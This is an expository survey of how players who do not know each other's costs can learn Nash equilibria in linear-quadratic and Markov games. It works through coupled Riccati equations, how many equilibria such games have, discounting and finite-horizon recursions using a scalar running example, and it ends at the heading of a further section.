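# Learning Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic and Markov games when players do not know each other's objectives

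## The games, what players observe, and the equilibrium they look for

Two firms sell the same good in one market. Each firm's output today affects the price both will face tomorrow, and neither knows the other's production costs. Economists and control engineers model such situations as dynamic games, in which several players act on a shared state that changes over time and each tries to keep its own total cost low. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Textbook methods compute an equilibrium from every player's costs. Researchers increasingly study whether players who lack this information can still reach an equilibrium by playing, observing and adjusting.

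Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, use the market as their main example. The price is sticky, meaning that next period's price is a weighted average of the current price and the price that demand would support at the current total output, plus a random shock. Each firm's marginal cost is private. Because the current price affects later prices, a firm that sells a large quantity now reduces its own future revenue as well as its rival's.

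Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, simulate two self-driving cars that meet at an intersection, each with its own degree of aggressiveness in its cost function. Each car's controller observes the state and both cars' control inputs, and uses them to estimate the other car's aggressiveness. If each controller wrongly assumes that its own car's aggressiveness is already known to the other, the estimates are biased and the cars may collide.

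### Markov games and linear-quadratic games

The general model behind both cases is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, and a cost function for each player. At every step, all players choose their actions at once, each incurs a cost that depends on the state and everyone's actions, and the game moves to its next state. The model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, when there is only one player, and to an ordinary payoff table that the players face repeatedly when there is only one state.

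A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Play may last a fixed number of steps, or it may continue forever with a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. Many papers have players maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which only changes the sign.

States and actions need not form a finite list. In a linear-quadratic (LQ) game they are numbers or vectors, the state moves linearly and the costs are quadratic. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, write the dynamics for N players as

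x(t+1) = A x(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t),

and player i pays the sum over all t of xᵀQᵢx + uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ. The matrix A drives the state when nobody acts, and Bᵢ carries player i's action into the state. Qᵢ and Rᵢ are player i's weights on a state away from zero and on its own effort, and these weights are what a rival typically does not know. In this version the players affect one another only through the state. Other versions put rivals' actions into the cost as well, and the sticky-price market needs a further term, the product of next period's price and the firm's output.

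Each player uses a linear policy uᵢ = −Kᵢx with feedback gain Kᵢ. Once all the gains are fixed, the state follows the closed loop x(t+1) = (A − B₁K₁ − … − B_N K_N)x(t). Costs stay finite only if the closed loop is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues lie inside the unit circle and the state decays to zero. Discounting relaxes this condition a little, because the cost at each step may then grow as long as it grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it.

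One small game will serve as a running example. Its state is a single number, and so is each player's action:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t).

Player i pays the sum over time of 0.25x² + uᵢ². Left alone, the state doubles at every step. Either player can restrain it, and each would rather the other bore the effort. With gains k₁ and k₂ the closed loop is the number c = 2 − k₁ − k₂, so from x = 1 the state after t steps is cᵗ. Player i therefore pays 0.25 + kᵢ² multiplied by 1 + c² + c⁴ + …, and summing the series gives

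Jᵢ = (0.25 + kᵢ²)/(1 − c²) when |c| < 1, and infinity otherwise.

*Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games* (Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) analyses the whole family of two-player games with one-dimensional states that includes this one. If both players use a gain of 1, then c = 0, the state reaches zero after one step, and each player's cost is 1.25. If both use 0.4, then c = 1.2, the state grows without limit, and both costs are infinite.

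### One player against fixed opponents

Suppose player 2 does nothing, so k₂ = 0. Player 1 then has a problem that control theory solved long ago, the linear-quadratic regulator. Write px² for the least total cost obtainable from state x. That cost has to equal the best player 1 can do by paying for one step and continuing optimally from wherever the step leads:

px² = the minimum over u of 0.25x² + u² + p(2x + u)².

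The minimising action is u = −[2p/(1 + p)]x. Putting it back into the equation gives p = 0.25 + 4p/(1 + p). Fixed-point equations that arise this way are called Riccati equations. The positive solution is p ≈ 3.33, so Player 1's optimal gain is about 1.54 and c ≈ 0.46.

The same argument works for vectors. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, start from the matrix form

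P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

with the optimal gain K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Control theory also guarantees that a linear policy is optimal here, so a player gives up nothing by ignoring more complicated ones.

Now let player 2 use any fixed gain k₂. Its action −k₂x is simply part of how the state moves, and player 1 faces

x(t+1) = (2 − k₂)x(t) + u₁(t).

Player 1's problem is the regulator problem with 2 − k₂ in place of 2. Player 2's cost weights do not appear in it, and they affect player 1 only by influencing player 2's choice of gain. In the matrix game, player i subtracts BⱼKⱼ from A for every opponent j and solves the resulting Riccati equation.

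The same is true of finite Markov games. When the opponents' policies are fixed, Yorulmaz and colleagues average the costs and transition probabilities over the opponents' random choices, which leaves the remaining player with a Markov decision process. That player can then use any method that solves ordinary control problems, even without knowing the opponents' objectives. The problem becomes harder when the opponents are also adjusting their policies.

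### Best response, equilibrium and the Nash gap

A player's best response is the policy that minimises its own cost while the others' policies stay fixed. In the running example a little calculus finds it. Raising kᵢ by a small amount lowers c by the same amount, and the derivative of Jᵢ with respect to kᵢ is zero exactly when

kᵢ(1 − c²) = c(0.25 + kᵢ²).

Dividing both sides by kᵢc gives the best-response condition

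kᵢ + 0.25/kᵢ = 1/c − c.

The division fails only if the opponent's gain is exactly 2. The opponent then brings the state to zero on its own, and the best response is a gain of 0. Salizzoni and colleagues rely on Fazel and colleagues' result that, in the regulator problem, a stabilising gain at which the derivative is zero is the optimum, not just a local minimum.

If the opponent's gain is 1, then c = 1 − kᵢ and the condition becomes kᵢ² + kᵢ/4 − 1/4 = 0, whose roots are about 0.39 and −0.64. The negative root gives c = 1.64, which is unstable, so the best response is 0.39. The player's cost is then 0.64, compared with 1.25 for matching the opponent's gain.

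The left side of the condition contains only the player's own gain and cost weight. The right side contains only c, which a player that sees the state can measure by dividing one state by the previous one. So in this game a player can check whether it is best-responding without knowing its opponent's cost, gain or actions. It does need to know how much its own action changes the state, which here is one unit per unit of action.

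A feedback Nash equilibrium is a set of feedback policies, each of which is a best response to the others. In the running example, it is a pair of gains that satisfies the best-response condition for both players at the same c, and the number of such pairs depends on the game's parameters. Any such pair must be stabilising, since either player can always secure a finite cost by choosing a gain that makes c zero. With several state variables, one player may be unable to secure a finite cost alone, so a pair of policies that gives both players infinite cost could count as an equilibrium. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) therefore includes stability of the closed loop in the definition. The same paper says that equilibria in nonlinear policies may exist but that no general method for computing them is known, so the literature concentrates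 on linear ones. Finite discounted Markov games, by contrast, always have an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state, provided players may randomise. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, credit this theorem to Fink (1964).

*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback policy as one that responds to the current state at every step, and an open-loop plan as one that fixes the whole sequence of actions from the initial state alone. According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), feedback and open-loop equilibria can differ greatly when the players' interests are neither identical nor exactly opposed. What follows covers only feedback policies.

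Feedback equilibria suit learning because players who are still experimenting will push the state to places equilibrium play would not have taken it, and a feedback equilibrium remains an equilibrium from there. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, calls this property strong time consistency, meaning that the policies still solve the rest of the game whatever the players did earlier.

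Progress is usually measured by the Nash gap, the most that any player could save by switching alone to its best response, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. When both players in the running example use a gain of 1, each could save 1.25 − 0.64 = 0.61 from x = 1 by switching, so the gap is 0.61. Donmez and colleagues use the corresponding ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can improve by more than ε. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, add up the players' savings instead, which would give 1.22 here. Both measures reach zero together, but the same numerical target means something different under each, and the difference can be large with many players.

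A small gap means only that no player can lower its cost much by switching alone. In the example, 0.39 is a player's best response if the other stays at 1. If both players switch from 1 to 0.39, the state grows by about 22 per cent at every step and both costs become infinite.

### What a player may know

The easiest case is the classical one, in which every player knows the dynamics and everyone's costs and can therefore compute the equilibria before play begins. In an LQ game, this means solving coupled Riccati equations, one per player, each of which contains the other players' gains. The only remaining uncertainty is which equilibrium the others will choose if there are several.

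Players who see their rivals' actions but not their cost functions are in the position of Soltanian and Zhang's cars. In the running example, player 1 sees u₂ and x, so it can calculate k₂ = −u₂/x from a single step if player 2 uses a fixed gain. It can respond to that gain directly. It can also look for a cost function that would make the gain a sensible choice, which is useful when player 2's present behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next.

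The firms in Chu and colleagues' model have less information. Each sees only the price and its own past output, and knows its own cost function. Other information may be unpublished, as in over-the-counter markets, or a firm may choose to ignore its rivals because software written for a single decision-maker is simpler to run. Chu and colleagues call learning rules that use only this information radically uncoupled, a term they take from Foster and Young. Under an uncoupled rule, a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoff functions, and a radically uncoupled rule does not use their actions either.

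In the least informative setting, a player sees only the cost of the actions it took. This is called bandit feedback. Chen and colleagues study it as payoff-based learning, where a player observes its own realised payoff but not its opponent's policy or actions. In *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2022), the players know the set of states and their own possible actions, see the current state and receive a reward. They do not know the reward function or the transition probabilities, or even that other players exist.

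In the running example, a player at this level who uses a gain of 1 against an opponent's gain of 1 observes a total cost of 1.25. To find out whether a gain of 0.9 would lower the cost, the player has to try it. The player then observes a cost of 1.07, but the comparison is valid only if the opponent's gain was still 1 during the second trial.

Some theorems assume feedback that does not fit these levels. Under full feedback, as Yorulmaz and colleagues define it, a player learns after each round the exact expected cost of each of its actions in every state, including actions it never tried. The player does not see its rivals' costs, so the learning rule can still be radically uncoupled. But few real firms get such complete feedback, so a convergence guarantee that relies on it is weaker evidence about markets or traffic than the label "radically uncoupled" suggests. Under their partial feedback,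 each player has only its own record of states, actions and costs.

Not knowing the dynamics is different from not knowing rivals' costs. A single controller with no rivals may still not know the dynamics matrices A and B, and Fazel and colleagues handle that case by estimating gradients from simulated trajectories. Chu and colleagues point to earlier work on quantity competition in which every firm knows the demand curve and only costs are private. In their own model, firms know neither the demand curve nor their rivals' costs. In Soltanian and Zhang's model, each controller knows how the cars move and is uncertain only about the other car's objective.

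The two kinds of ignorance interact. In the running example, a player who knows the equation of motion does not need to see its opponent's action, because it can calculate that action: u₂(t) = x(t+1) − 2x(t) − u₁(t). This would not work if there were a third player, since the calculation would give only the sum of the two unseen actions. It would also fail if random shocks affected the state or if the player did not know the coefficient 2. Two papers in which players cannot observe their opponents' actions may therefore make quite different assumptions, depending on what the players know about the dynamics.

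Game theory's older way of treating private objectives comes from John Harsanyi's 1967 paper *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*. Each player has a probability distribution over whatever it does not know, such as the others' payoff functions. In most of the paper, all of these distributions derive from a single basic distribution, which later writers call a common prior over the players' types. Suppose player 2's weight on the state could be 0.25 or 4, with odds that both players accept. An equilibrium of that Bayesian game specifies what player 2 would do with each weight, and a policy for player 1 that is best on average over the two.

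A learning player needs no such prior. Player 2's weight is a fixed number, player 1 adjusts to what player 2 does, and the target is the equilibrium of the game with the true costs. A player who uses Bayes' rule may still be solving this learning problem. Soltanian and Zhang's controllers, for example, update their estimates by Bayes' rule in the reported experiments, but at each step they solve an ordinary game as if the current estimate were correct.

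A Bayesian equilibrium covers every move, provided the shared prior exists, whereas a learning guarantee covers only where play ends up. Players can do worse along the way. In Chu and colleagues' simulated two-firm markets, the firms earned less while learning than they would have at equilibrium.

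## Working out which equilibria a linear-quadratic game has

The designer of a learning rule needs to know which equilibria a game has, because the rule can only converge to an equilibrium that exists. Some LQ games have no equilibrium in linear policies, some have exactly one, and others have several that give the players different costs.

Having several equilibria is a problem when players learn separately, because they may learn gains from different equilibria. In the running example, one equilibrium gives player 1 a gain of 1.309 and player 2 a gain of 0.191, and another swaps the two numbers. If player 1 uses its gain from the first and player 2 uses its gain from the second, both gains are 1.309, the closed loop is −0.618, and each player's cost is 3.18, which is higher than either player's cost at any equilibrium. If each player instead uses its gain from the other equilibrium, both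 gains are 0.191, the closed loop is 1.618, and both costs are infinite.

The calculations below use every player's cost function. Learning players do not know these functions, but a researcher testing a learning rule on a simulated game does, and can work out beforehand where the rule should converge.

### The coupled Riccati equations

Write A₋ᵢ = A − Σⱼ≠ᵢ BⱼKⱼ for the matrix that drives the state when player i does nothing. At an equilibrium every player has solved the regulator problem that its opponents leave it, so for each i

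Kᵢ = (Rᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢBᵢ)⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢA₋ᵢ,

Pᵢ = Qᵢ + A₋ᵢᵀPᵢ(A₋ᵢ − BᵢKᵢ).

These are the coupled Riccati equations. Player i's cost from state x is xᵀPᵢx, and the matrix in the last bracket is the closed-loop matrix. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* proves that if every Qᵢ is positive definite, meaning that any nonzero state adds to every player's cost, then every positive definite solution stabilises the system and gives an equilibrium.

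A single Riccati equation has one unknown matrix, P, and under standard assumptions it has one stabilising solution. In the game, player i's equation also contains A₋ᵢ, which depends on the other players' gains. Those gains depend on the other players' P matrices, which depend in turn on Kᵢ. The equations therefore have to be solved together. With N players and n state variables, they have N·n(n+1)/2 unknowns, and there may be several acceptable solutions or none.

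The equilibrium equations are more complicated in discrete time than in continuous time. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (Varga, 2026) sets out the continuous-time game, in which the equilibrium gain is Kᵢ = Rᵢᵢ⁻¹BᵢᵀPᵢ. This gain is linear in the player's own matrix Pᵢ and doesn't contain any other player's gain, so substituting it leaves equations that are quadratic in the unknowns. *Feedback Nash equilibria for scalar N-player linear quadratic dynamic games* (Nortmann, Sassano and Mylvaganam, 2024) notes that in discrete time each gain depends explicitly on all the others and the equations are cubic. The gains depend on each other because discrete-time actions last for a whole step. The value to a player of an extra unit of effort therefore depends on the state at the end of the step, which the opponents' simultaneous actions help determine.

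The running example shows the difference in numbers. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two players' costs from x = 1. The gain equation for player 1 is k₁ = (2 − k₂)p₁/(1 + p₁), and player 2's is the same with the labels swapped. Solving the pair gives

kᵢ = 2pᵢ/(1 + p₁ + p₂) and c = 2/(1 + p₁ + p₂).

So player 1's gain depends on player 2's cost as well as its own. In the continuous-time counterpart, kᵢ would simply equal pᵢ.

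### The three equilibria of the running example

The best-response condition from the previous section is a quicker route to the solutions. Multiplied through by the gain, it becomes

k² − (1/c − c)k + 0.25 = 0.

Both players have the same weights and face the same closed loop c, so both equilibrium gains must be roots of this quadratic. Its roots have product 0.25 and sum 1/c − c. The players use either different roots or the same one.

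In the first case, k₁ and k₂ are different roots, so k₁k₂ = 0.25 and k₁ + k₂ = 1/c − c. The dynamics also require k₁ + k₂ = 2 − c. Setting the two sums equal gives 1/c = 2, so c = 1/2 and k₁ + k₂ = 1.5. The gains are therefore (1.5 ± √1.25)/2, or about 1.309 and 0.191, and either player can have the larger gain.

If both use the same gain k, then c = 2 − 2k, and the condition becomes

4k³ − 12k² + 5k + 1 = 0.

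The roots are −0.146, 0.699 and 2.448. The first gives a closed-loop coefficient of 2.29 and the last gives −2.90, so only 0.699 keeps costs finite.

The gain equation rearranges to kᵢ = pᵢc, so a best-responding player's cost from x = 1 is its gain divided by c.

| Gains (k₁, k₂) | Closed loop | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.699, 0.699) | 0.603 | 1.159 | 1.159 |
| (1.309, 0.191) | 0.5 | 2.618 | 0.382 |
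| (0.191, 1.309) | 0.5 | 0.382 | 2.618 |

In the unequal equilibria, one player applies nearly all the control and has almost seven times the other's cost. It would prefer the other player to do more, but it cannot bring that about by changing its own gain. When the other player's gain is 0.191, the state would grow by a factor of 1.809 per step without the first player's control, and the first player minimizes its own cost by using a gain of 1.309. Later sections discuss which of the three equilibria is preferable and which of them learners reach.

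The unequal pair exists because the state grows quickly when nobody acts. With a general number a in place of the 2 in the dynamics, the same argument gives c = 1/a and k₁ + k₂ = a − 1/a, and k₁k₂ is still 0.25. Two different positive numbers with that product must add up to more than 1, which requires a > 1.618. When a is smaller, only the equal equilibrium remains. The game therefore has one equilibrium when a = 1.5 and three when a = 2.

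### Counting equilibria when the state is a single number

The hand calculation relied on the players having equal weights. For two players with any positive weights, Salizzoni and colleagues start from the two best-response equations, which are cubic polynomials in k₁ and k₂. A general theorem of algebra allows such a pair up to nine common solutions. The authors then use a Gröbner basis, a systematic way of eliminating unknowns from polynomial equations, to obtain a single fifth-degree polynomial in k₂ alone. Every equilibrium value of k₂ is one of its roots. For the running example the polynomial, after multiplication by 8, is

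16k⁵ − 72k⁴ + 96k³ − 38k² − k + 1 = (4k³ − 12k² + 5k + 1)(4k² − 6k + 1).

The first factor is the cubic for equal gains. The second has the roots 1.309 and 0.191.

A fifth-degree polynomial can have five real roots, but Salizzoni and colleagues prove that at most three are equilibria. A player's best response has the same sign as the growth that the opponent leaves uncorrected and is no larger in magnitude, so for positive a, both equilibrium gains lie between 0 and a. The polynomial always has one root below 0 and one above a, which leaves at most three. In the running example, the excluded roots are −0.146 and 2.448.

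The same property proves that an equilibrium exists. Take a gain for player 1, find player 2's best response to it, and then find player 1's best response to that. If the final gain equals the starting gain, that gain and player 2's response to it form an equilibrium. In the running example, a starting gain of 0 leads to 0.11, which is higher, and a starting gain of 2 leads to 1.54, which is lower. The final gain varies continuously with the starting gain, so the two must be equal somewhere between 0 and 2. They are equal at 0.191, 0.699 and 1.309.

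The discriminant of the polynomial gives a test that avoids finding the roots. It is computed from the coefficients and is zero exactly when two roots coincide. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that a negative discriminant implies a unique equilibrium and that a zero discriminant implies at most two. A positive discriminant does not determine the number of equilibria. In their numerical example, player 1 has weights 0.5 on the state and 1 on effort, player 2 has weight 1 on the state, and a ranges from nearly 0 to 4. For small a the discriminant is positive and there is one equilibrium. As a increases, the discriminant turns negative, still with one equilibrium, and then positive again, with three. There are exactly two equilibria at the second value of a where the discriminant is zero. The running example also has a positive discriminant, so one has to compute the roots to count its equilibria.

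Researchers settled the continuous-time case earlier. According to Salizzoni and colleagues, a 1995 paper by Li and Gajic claimed that the equilibrium is unique under mild conditions, but Jacob Engwerda disproved this by showing that two-player games with a one-dimensional state have either one equilibrium or three.

With more players the number grows quickly. Nortmann and colleagues treat N players and use a graph in place of the polynomial. Let ξ = ½(1/c − c). Solving the best-response condition for each player's gain, with all players' actions scaled to move the state one for one, gives

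kᵢ = ξ ± √(ξ² − σᵢ),

where σᵢ is the player's weight on the state divided by its weight on effort (0.25 in the running example). Each player takes either the plus sign, a high gain, or the minus sign, a low one. The dynamics require c plus all the gains to add up to a. For each of the 2ᴺ ways of assigning signs, one can draw c + k₁ + … + k_N as a curve over ξ. The equilibria are the points where a horizontal line at height a crosses one of the curves.

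As ξ increases, a high gain grows without limit and a low gain shrinks towards zero. Every curve with at least one high-gain player therefore eventually reaches any height, but the curve on which every player has a low gain does not. This is why Nortmann and colleagues find 2ᴺ − 1 equilibria when |a| is large. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, credit them with proving that no such game has more. The maximum is three for two players, as before, and 1,023 for ten.

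Nortmann and colleagues also give conditions for existence and uniqueness. If at least one player has a positive weight on the state, an equilibrium exists for every a. If no weight is negative and the state would decay by itself (|a| < 1), the equilibrium is unique. If all the weights are zero and |a| = 1, no equilibrium exists. In that case the state doesn't affect any player's cost, but an equilibrium has to make the state decay. A player whose opponents already make it decay does best with a gain of zero, which gives it zero cost. If only one player has a nonzero gain, that player can always lower its cost by making its gain a little smaller. So no set of gains is a best response for every player at once.

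A negative weight means that a player benefits when the state is away from zero. Games with negative weights can have several equilibria even when the state decays quickly by itself. Nortmann and colleagues find three equilibria in a three-player example with a = 0.3 and weights 0.1, −0.8 and −0.9. By Engwerda's theorem, the corresponding continuous-time games always have exactly one equilibrium when the state decays fast enough.

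Cavalagli and colleagues look closely at identical players, where the source of the large numbers is easy to see. Some of the players use a high gain and the rest a low one. Every way of choosing who belongs to which group is a separate equilibrium, even though the state moves in the same way under all of them. They find that a game of N identical players reaches the maximum count if

|a| ≥ √σ(N − 1) + √(σ + 1)

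when there is no discounting. With σ = 0.25 and two players the right-hand side is 1.618, the threshold found by hand above. (At exactly that value the three equilibria merge into one.) With ten players it is 5.618. The proof assumes a regularity about the number of roots that the authors observed numerically and could not establish analytically. In their tests with seven players the count ranged from 1 to 127. It was highest when the players had similar costs and fell as the costs became more unequal.

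### Discounted games

The equilibria discussed so far all make the state decay. With a discount factor γ, however, costs stay finite as long as |c| < 1/√γ, and Cavalagli and colleagues show that the state can grow even at an equilibrium.

With γ = 0.25, the running example has one equilibrium, in which both gains are 0.26, the closed loop is 1.48, and each player's cost from x = 1 is 0.70. The state grows by 48 per cent at every step, but neither player can lower its own cost by preventing this. Most of the cost of the growth comes in later steps, which have very little weight at this discount factor.

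Cavalagli and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out. When the costs are finite, the closed loop at an equilibrium has absolute value at most √(σ + 1/γ) − √σ, where σ is the largest of the players' weights. In the running example, where σ = 0.25, this bound is below 1 exactly when γ > 0.5, which guarantees a stable state. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a seven-player game with a = 5, weights between 0.1 and 0.2, and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.5, they found equilibria with a growing state at the lower discount factors. As γ rose, the number of stabilising equilibria came to equal the total.

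This matters to anyone who adopts a discount factor from reinforcement learning, where discounting is routine. Players could converge to a Nash equilibrium at which the physical system they control is unstable, and a test that only compares their costs with equilibrium costs would not detect the instability.

### Games with several state variables

Much less is known when the state is a vector. The argument that excludes two of the five roots uses a property of one-dimensional best responses, and Salizzoni and colleagues state that it does not carry over to vector states. Even with a one-dimensional state, their algebra software did not finish the elimination for three players. For continuous-time games with several state variables, they cite Engwerda's result that there may be no equilibrium, one, or many.

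An equilibrium can exist only if the players could stabilise the system if they all cooperated, since otherwise no set of policies makes the state decay. This condition is easy to check but far from sufficient.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Finite-Horizon Approximation of an Infinite-Horizon Feedback Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions on the matrices that do guarantee an equilibrium. They count a policy change as a possible deviation only if it keeps the closed loop stable. In the usual form of the game, their conditions are ‖A‖ < 1 and

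‖A‖ + 5κ(‖B₁‖ + … + ‖B_N‖) < 1,

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and κ rises with the weights on the state and falls as effort becomes more expensive. The system must decay by itself, and the players must have little influence over it. In a one-dimensional game with a = 0.5 and the running example's weights, κ is 0.5, and each unit of action may move the state by less than 0.1. Nortmann and colleagues' theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium for a = 0.5 however strong the actions are. Huang and colleagues themselves call their conditions conservative, but theirs apply to any number of state variables.

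Even these conditions do not guarantee a unique equilibrium when players have nonzero targets. Huang and colleagues construct a game with four players and three state variables in which each player wants the system's output near its own reference value. The game meets their conditions but has a continuum of stabilising equilibria in policies of the form "gain times state plus a constant". A learner could reach one of these equilibria and still appear to fail if its result is measured by distance from another.

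### Finite horizons and why they may not settle

If play lasts a fixed number of steps T, the equilibria are much easier to find. Start from the last step, where the cost of the final state is given, and work backwards. At each step the matrices Pᵢ for the following step are already known, and the gain equations become linear in the unknown gains:

RᵢKᵢ + BᵢᵀPᵢ(B₁K₁ + … + B_N K_N) = BᵢᵀPᵢA, for every i.

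The players' best-response conditions at each step form one linear system. The game has a unique feedback equilibrium exactly when this system has a unique solution at every step, a classical result from Başar and Olsder's textbook on dynamic games. Anyone who knows all the players' costs can check this condition while computing the equilibrium.

With a single player the system always has a unique solution. In the running example it does too, because its determinant is 1 + p₁ + p₂, which is never zero. With more state variables it can fail. Take two state variables that stay where they are unless somebody pushes them. Player 1 can push x₁, player 2 can push x₂, and one move remains. Each player pays its squared action plus a cost on where the state ends up, which is (x₁ + 2x₂)² + x₂² for player 1 and (x₂ + 2x₁)² + x₁² for player 2. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

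2u₁ + 2u₂ = −x₁ − 2x₂ and 2u₁ + 2u₂ = −2x₁ − x₂.

The game has no equilibrium if x₁ and x₂ differ before the move, because the two equations then contradict each other, and infinitely many if they are equal. Yet in both cases each player has a unique best response to any move by the other. According to *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, no known conditions on the game's matrices guarantee solvability in advance.

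Solving a game over a long finite horizon is one way to look for an infinite-horizon equilibrium, but the players' costs for the final state can determine which equilibrium results. With a single player, the backward recursion always converges to the same solution whatever the final cost, which affects only the last few steps.

The recursion for the running example is short enough to do by hand. Going back one step changes each player's cost to

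pᵢ(new) = 0.25 + 4pᵢ(1 + pᵢ)/(1 + p₁ + p₂)².

With no cost on the final state, both players' cost coefficients are 0, 0.25, 0.81, 1.10, 1.15 at successive steps and approach 1.159, their value at the equilibrium where the players share the control equally. If player 1 alone has a cost of 0.1x² on the final state, the coefficients for players 1 and 2 become (0.61, 0.25), (1.39, 0.61), (1.73, 0.69) and approach (2.618, 0.382), their values at the equilibrium where player 1 supplies most of the control.

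Subtracting one player's formula from the other's shows why. Each backward step multiplies the difference p₁ − p₂ by 4/(1 + p₁ + p₂). If the difference is zero, it stays zero. Near the equal equilibrium the multiplier is 4/3.32, or about 1.2, so even a tiny difference grows until the two costs add up to 3. Over a long enough horizon, a tiny difference in the final costs therefore determines which player bears the burden for the whole game.

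*Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* generalizes this picture. When the weights are positive definite, the recursion's fixed points are exactly the stationary equilibria of the infinite-horizon game. Using an equilibrium's P matrices as the final costs makes it the outcome of a finite-horizon game, but this requires already knowing the equilibrium. In a one-dimensional game with a = 5, the recursion led to one of the game's three equilibria for every final cost combination in a grid of a million. Two of the equilibria attracted the recursion, and the third was a saddle point, like the equal equilibrium above.

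With several state variables, the recursion sometimes does not converge. In the paper's runs on randomly generated games with random final costs, all the one-dimensional games converged, but the share that converged fell as the number of state variables rose. Some runs ended in a repeating cycle of gains. Others stayed bounded but never settled, including a three-player game with two state variables for which gradient descent found an equilibrium. So a recursion's failure to converge is not evidence that a game has no equilibrium.

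The paper proves that if the recursion has an exact cycle, then playing its gains in order, repeatedly, is a Nash equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game, even though the game never changes. Its evidence that such cycles exist is numerical, so what looks like repetition could be a very slow drift. In one simulated cycle of length five, the gains at one step gave an unstable closed loop, with an eigenvalue of magnitude 3.2. The complete cycle stabilises the system, but a player who recomputed a finite-horizon plan at every step and applied only its first action could end up using the unstable gains every time.

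Huang and colleagues study this practice of replanning and give conditions under which the recursion from zero final cost converges geometrically. For one range of parameters, the error in the cost matrices after k steps is at most 0.8 × 0.64ᵏ, or about 0.0001 after twenty steps. Players can then choose different planning horizons, apply only the first action of each plan, and still end up close to the equilibrium costs if the shortest horizon is long enough.

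Outside those conditions, planning further ahead can be worse. In a four-player example where the first three players plan 5 steps ahead, player 4's cost is 198 if it plans 6 steps ahead and 1,752 if it plans 400 ahead. If all four players used very long horizons, player 4's cost at the resulting equilibrium would be 1,016. All four players have lower costs with horizons of 5, 5, 5 and 6 than at that equilibrium.

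### Computing equilibria when every cost is known

When the state is one-dimensional, all the equilibria can be found. For N players, Cavalagli and colleagues solve one equation in one unknown for each of the 2ᴺ sign patterns and discard the infeasible solutions. With seven players, that is 128 equations. If the players are identical, about N/2 equations are enough.

With several state variables, the available methods search for one equilibrium iteratively. Value iteration is the backward recursion described above. Policy iteration alternates between computing each player's cost under the current gains, which takes one linear equation per player (a Lyapunov equation), and solving the stacked linear system for new gains. For the continuous-time game, Varga uses a method built on separate Lyapunov equations and a Newton–Raphson method that updates all the players' matrices jointly. In best-response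 iteration, players repeatedly replace their gains with best responses.

The choice of method can determine which equilibrium is found, or whether one is found at all. Suppose both gains in the running example start at 1. Policy iteration computes a cost of 1.25 for each player and sets both gains to 2 × 1.25/3.5 = 0.714. The next two rounds give 0.693 and 0.701, approaching the equal equilibrium at 0.699. If the players instead take turns best-responding, the gains are 0.39 for player 1, 1.07 for player 2, 0.34 for player 1 and 1.13 for player 2, approaching the equilibrium with gains 0.191 and 1.309. If both best-respond at the same time, both gains are 0.39 after the first round, 1.07 after the second, and so on through the same sequence. They end up alternating between both at 0.191 and both at 1.309, and never reach an equilibrium.

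Guarantees for these methods are mostly local. Huang and colleagues describe four algorithms based on policy and value iteration, which Nortmann and co-authors proposed in a separate paper. Under certain conditions, each algorithm converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. Checking these conditions requires the derivative of the update at that equilibrium, so one must already know the equilibrium.

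As recently as November 2026, Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, described infinite-horizon equilibria as notoriously hard to compute except in zero-sum games. They obtain a guarantee by changing the game so that each player plans against an imaginary adversary, who can shift the opponents' actions away from their policies but incurs a penalty for doing so. When the penalty is high, the adversary does nothing and the game is the original one. When it is low enough, and each player's worst-case control problem has a solution, the altered game has exactly one equilibrium within a large region of feedback gains. Simultaneous best-response iteration converges to it at a geometric rate from anywhere in that region.

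The guarantee holds because a cautious player's best response changes little when an opponent's gain changes, unlike in the running example, where strong responses cause cycling. The result is an equilibrium among players who hedge against one another, and its gains generally differ from those of any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Finding the original equilibria of a game with several state variables still requires running an iterative solver from many starting points, and the search may miss some.

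## What is possible when each player's rule uses only its own payoffs

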